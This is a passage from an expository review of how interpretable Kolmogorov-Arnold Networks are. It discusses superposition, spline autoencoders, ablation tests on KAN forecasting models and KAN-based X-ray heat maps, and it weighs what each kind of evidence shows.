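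This is a small version of the packing in Kolmogorov's theorem, where one number stores all the coordinates of a point. An MLP with a single ReLU node in the middle could not recover r this way, because its output could only rise or only fall as the node's value increased. Flexible curves may therefore make it easier to pack several features into a node, although the example does not show that training produces such solutions.

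Networks can also calculate with features stored in this way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) gives the example of a small network that computes absolute values while its features share nodes. Making one part of a network more readable can also move the difficulty elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an attempt to make MLP nodes specialise by having strongly active nodes suppress the others. More nodes came to represent a single concept, but other features remained at low levels in the suppressed nodes, and a later normalisation step amplified them again.

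No published work seems to have measured superposition inside KANs. The closest work, *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026), studies a weather transformer with 20.5 million parameters rather than a KAN. It uses a sparse autoencoder with learned splines in place of ReLUs. One of the autoencoder's features responds to heatwaves over western Europe, and another to typhoons in the western Pacific. Changing individual features shifted the transformer's temperature forecasts by up to 3 degrees.

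The spline version kept 975 of its 1,024 features in use, compared with 566 for an ordinary autoencoder, but the two counts use different criteria. The spline version also reproduced the weather model's internal values slightly less well. Cheon calls nonlinear activations essential for this kind of work, but the ordinary autoencoder found the typhoon feature too. The spline version is also a separate model used to explain the weather model. A network that is readable by construction should not need a separate explanation model, but a large KAN with superposition might.

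### Testing explanations by intervention

Many papers still offer plots as their evidence that a KAN is interpretable. *DecompKAN* (2026), which presents a forecasting design, is a typical example. It plots the eight most active curves from the first KAN layer of each branch and observes that they oscillate for weather data and look more like thresholds for body-sensor data. The plots do not establish that these curves matter to the forecasts. *Temporal Functional Circuits* (Mysore, 2026) reports that replacing the KAN in this design with a linear layer improved the forecasts on one dataset.

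Mysore argues that "visualizing learned splines is not the same as explaining forecasts". A curve does not show which past measurements reached it, whether later layers cancel its output, or whether the forecast would change without it. To answer these questions, Mysore built a model that adds a KAN correction to a linear forecast, with a gate between 0 and 1 that controls the size of the correction. Mysore explains each edge with its curve, the time steps it responds to, an importance score and the effect of removing it.

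With the settings in the paper, the first KAN layer in each branch has about 84,000 edges. Mysore ranked them by the difference between the highest and lowest points of each curve. On weather data, deleting the top 50 raised the forecasting error by 0.15%, while deleting 50 at random made no measurable difference, so the ranking finds edges that the model uses. Removing only the spline from the top 20 edges and keeping the silu term did 41% as much damage as deleting those edges, so the learned shapes contribute something. On a dataset for which the model barely used its KAN, the figure was 6%.

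On the weather data, the KAN correction was on average 38% as large as the forecast, yet no small group of edges that Mysore tested accounted for much of the accuracy. The accuracy seems to depend on a great many edge functions, which would make it hard to explain the forecasts by inspecting a few. By contrast, hiding the five time steps that a standard attribution method ranked highest roughly doubled the error.

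The importance score raises another doubt. It multiplies an edge's output by the forecast's sensitivity to that output. Deleting the edges it ranked highest had only a twentieth of the effect of deleting those ranked highest by curve height, even though the score seems like the better guide. Mysore takes this as support for ranking by height, but it is also a reason to distrust the score.

Mysore also generated data in which each value depended on the values 3 and 12 steps earlier, and tested whether the KAN method could identify those steps. It scored 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about six times better than chance. Integrated gradients, a standard method that also works on MLPs, scored 0.53, but the KAN method has the advantage of linking time steps to particular edges. Because an MLP correction gave about equally accurate forecasts, Mysore bases the case for KANs on interpretability,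 while conceding that the edges are "inspectable but not automatically human-semantic".

In *KANEx*, Shailya, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of chest X-ray diagnoses. They froze pretrained image networks and replaced only the final classifier with a KAN. To see which regions of an X-ray support a diagnosis, they passed each region's features through this classifier and turned the scores into a heat map. They then measured how quickly the network's confidence fell as they removed the highlighted regions step by step, and how quickly it recovered as they put them back.

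Their maps did much better on this test than Grad-CAM, a common method that estimates importance from gradients. The table gives the scores (higher is better) for one of the image networks, a ResNet.

| Classifier | Heat-map method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Grad-CAM | 3.91 |
| KAN | Grad-CAM | 3.89 |
| KAN | Region by region | 9.12 |

Switching to a KAN made no difference when the method of making the map stayed the same. The improvement came with a new method, which needs only a classifier that can score one region at a time. An MLP can do that too, but Shailya and colleagues don't report a comparison with an MLP using the new method. The method also doesn't require anyone to look at an edge function, and the classifier's input features come from a frozen network that remains as opaque as before.

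The maps also matched doctors' markings poorly. With a transformer as the image network, the overlap between the map and the marked area was about 8% of their combined area, compared with 6.6% for Grad-CAM on the original network. A language model then received the X-ray, the heat map and the diagnosis and wrote a report justifying the diagnosis. Such a report can sound convincing without describing how the classifier reached its answer. Shailya and colleagues plan to have clinicians evaluate the system but have not yet done so.

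### How far each kind of interpretability reaches

There seem to be no published user studies of KANs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists five things that an evaluation of an explanation should cover: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether it stays the same across random seeds, whether the parts it names are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can interpret it. The review's proposed test for the last is to compare how often people correctly predict a model's behaviour with and without the explanation. A study of KANs could do this with a few dozen volunteers and a small network.

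The review treats interpretability as a matter of degree. It lists formula extraction as the benefit of KANs and their unproven scalability as the main limitation. It also covers a rival design that has gone further on circuits. Researchers trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, in some cases more than 99% of them, and isolated small circuits for particular tasks. Removing parts of the network confirmed that these circuits were both necessary and sufficient, which is the kind of evidence about a whole mechanism that the KAN audits lack. The approach takes much more computation than normal training and becomes difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, so it has not solved the problem of scale either.

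Seeing every curve has the most support of the three abilities that "interpretable" can refer to. Alves and Vicente demonstrated it for all the KAN layers of a model with about ten million parameters, and the same program could presumably draw the curves of a larger model.

Researchers have been able to state the whole function only for far smaller networks. One of the best examples is the photonic-crystal classifier of Ghorashi and colleagues, which has three inputs and four hidden nodes after pruning. Nobody has a formula for what even one KAN layer of the language model does, or a description of it in words.

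There is good evidence that people can predict and deliberately change the behaviour of additive models, where redrawing a curve has a known effect on every prediction. In larger KANs, researchers can predict that removing some edges will do little harm and removing others slightly more. This is much less than choosing a behaviour, finding the curves responsible and editing them to correct it. The KAN adapters that changed facts in Llama 2 did so through further training, without anyone reading their curves.
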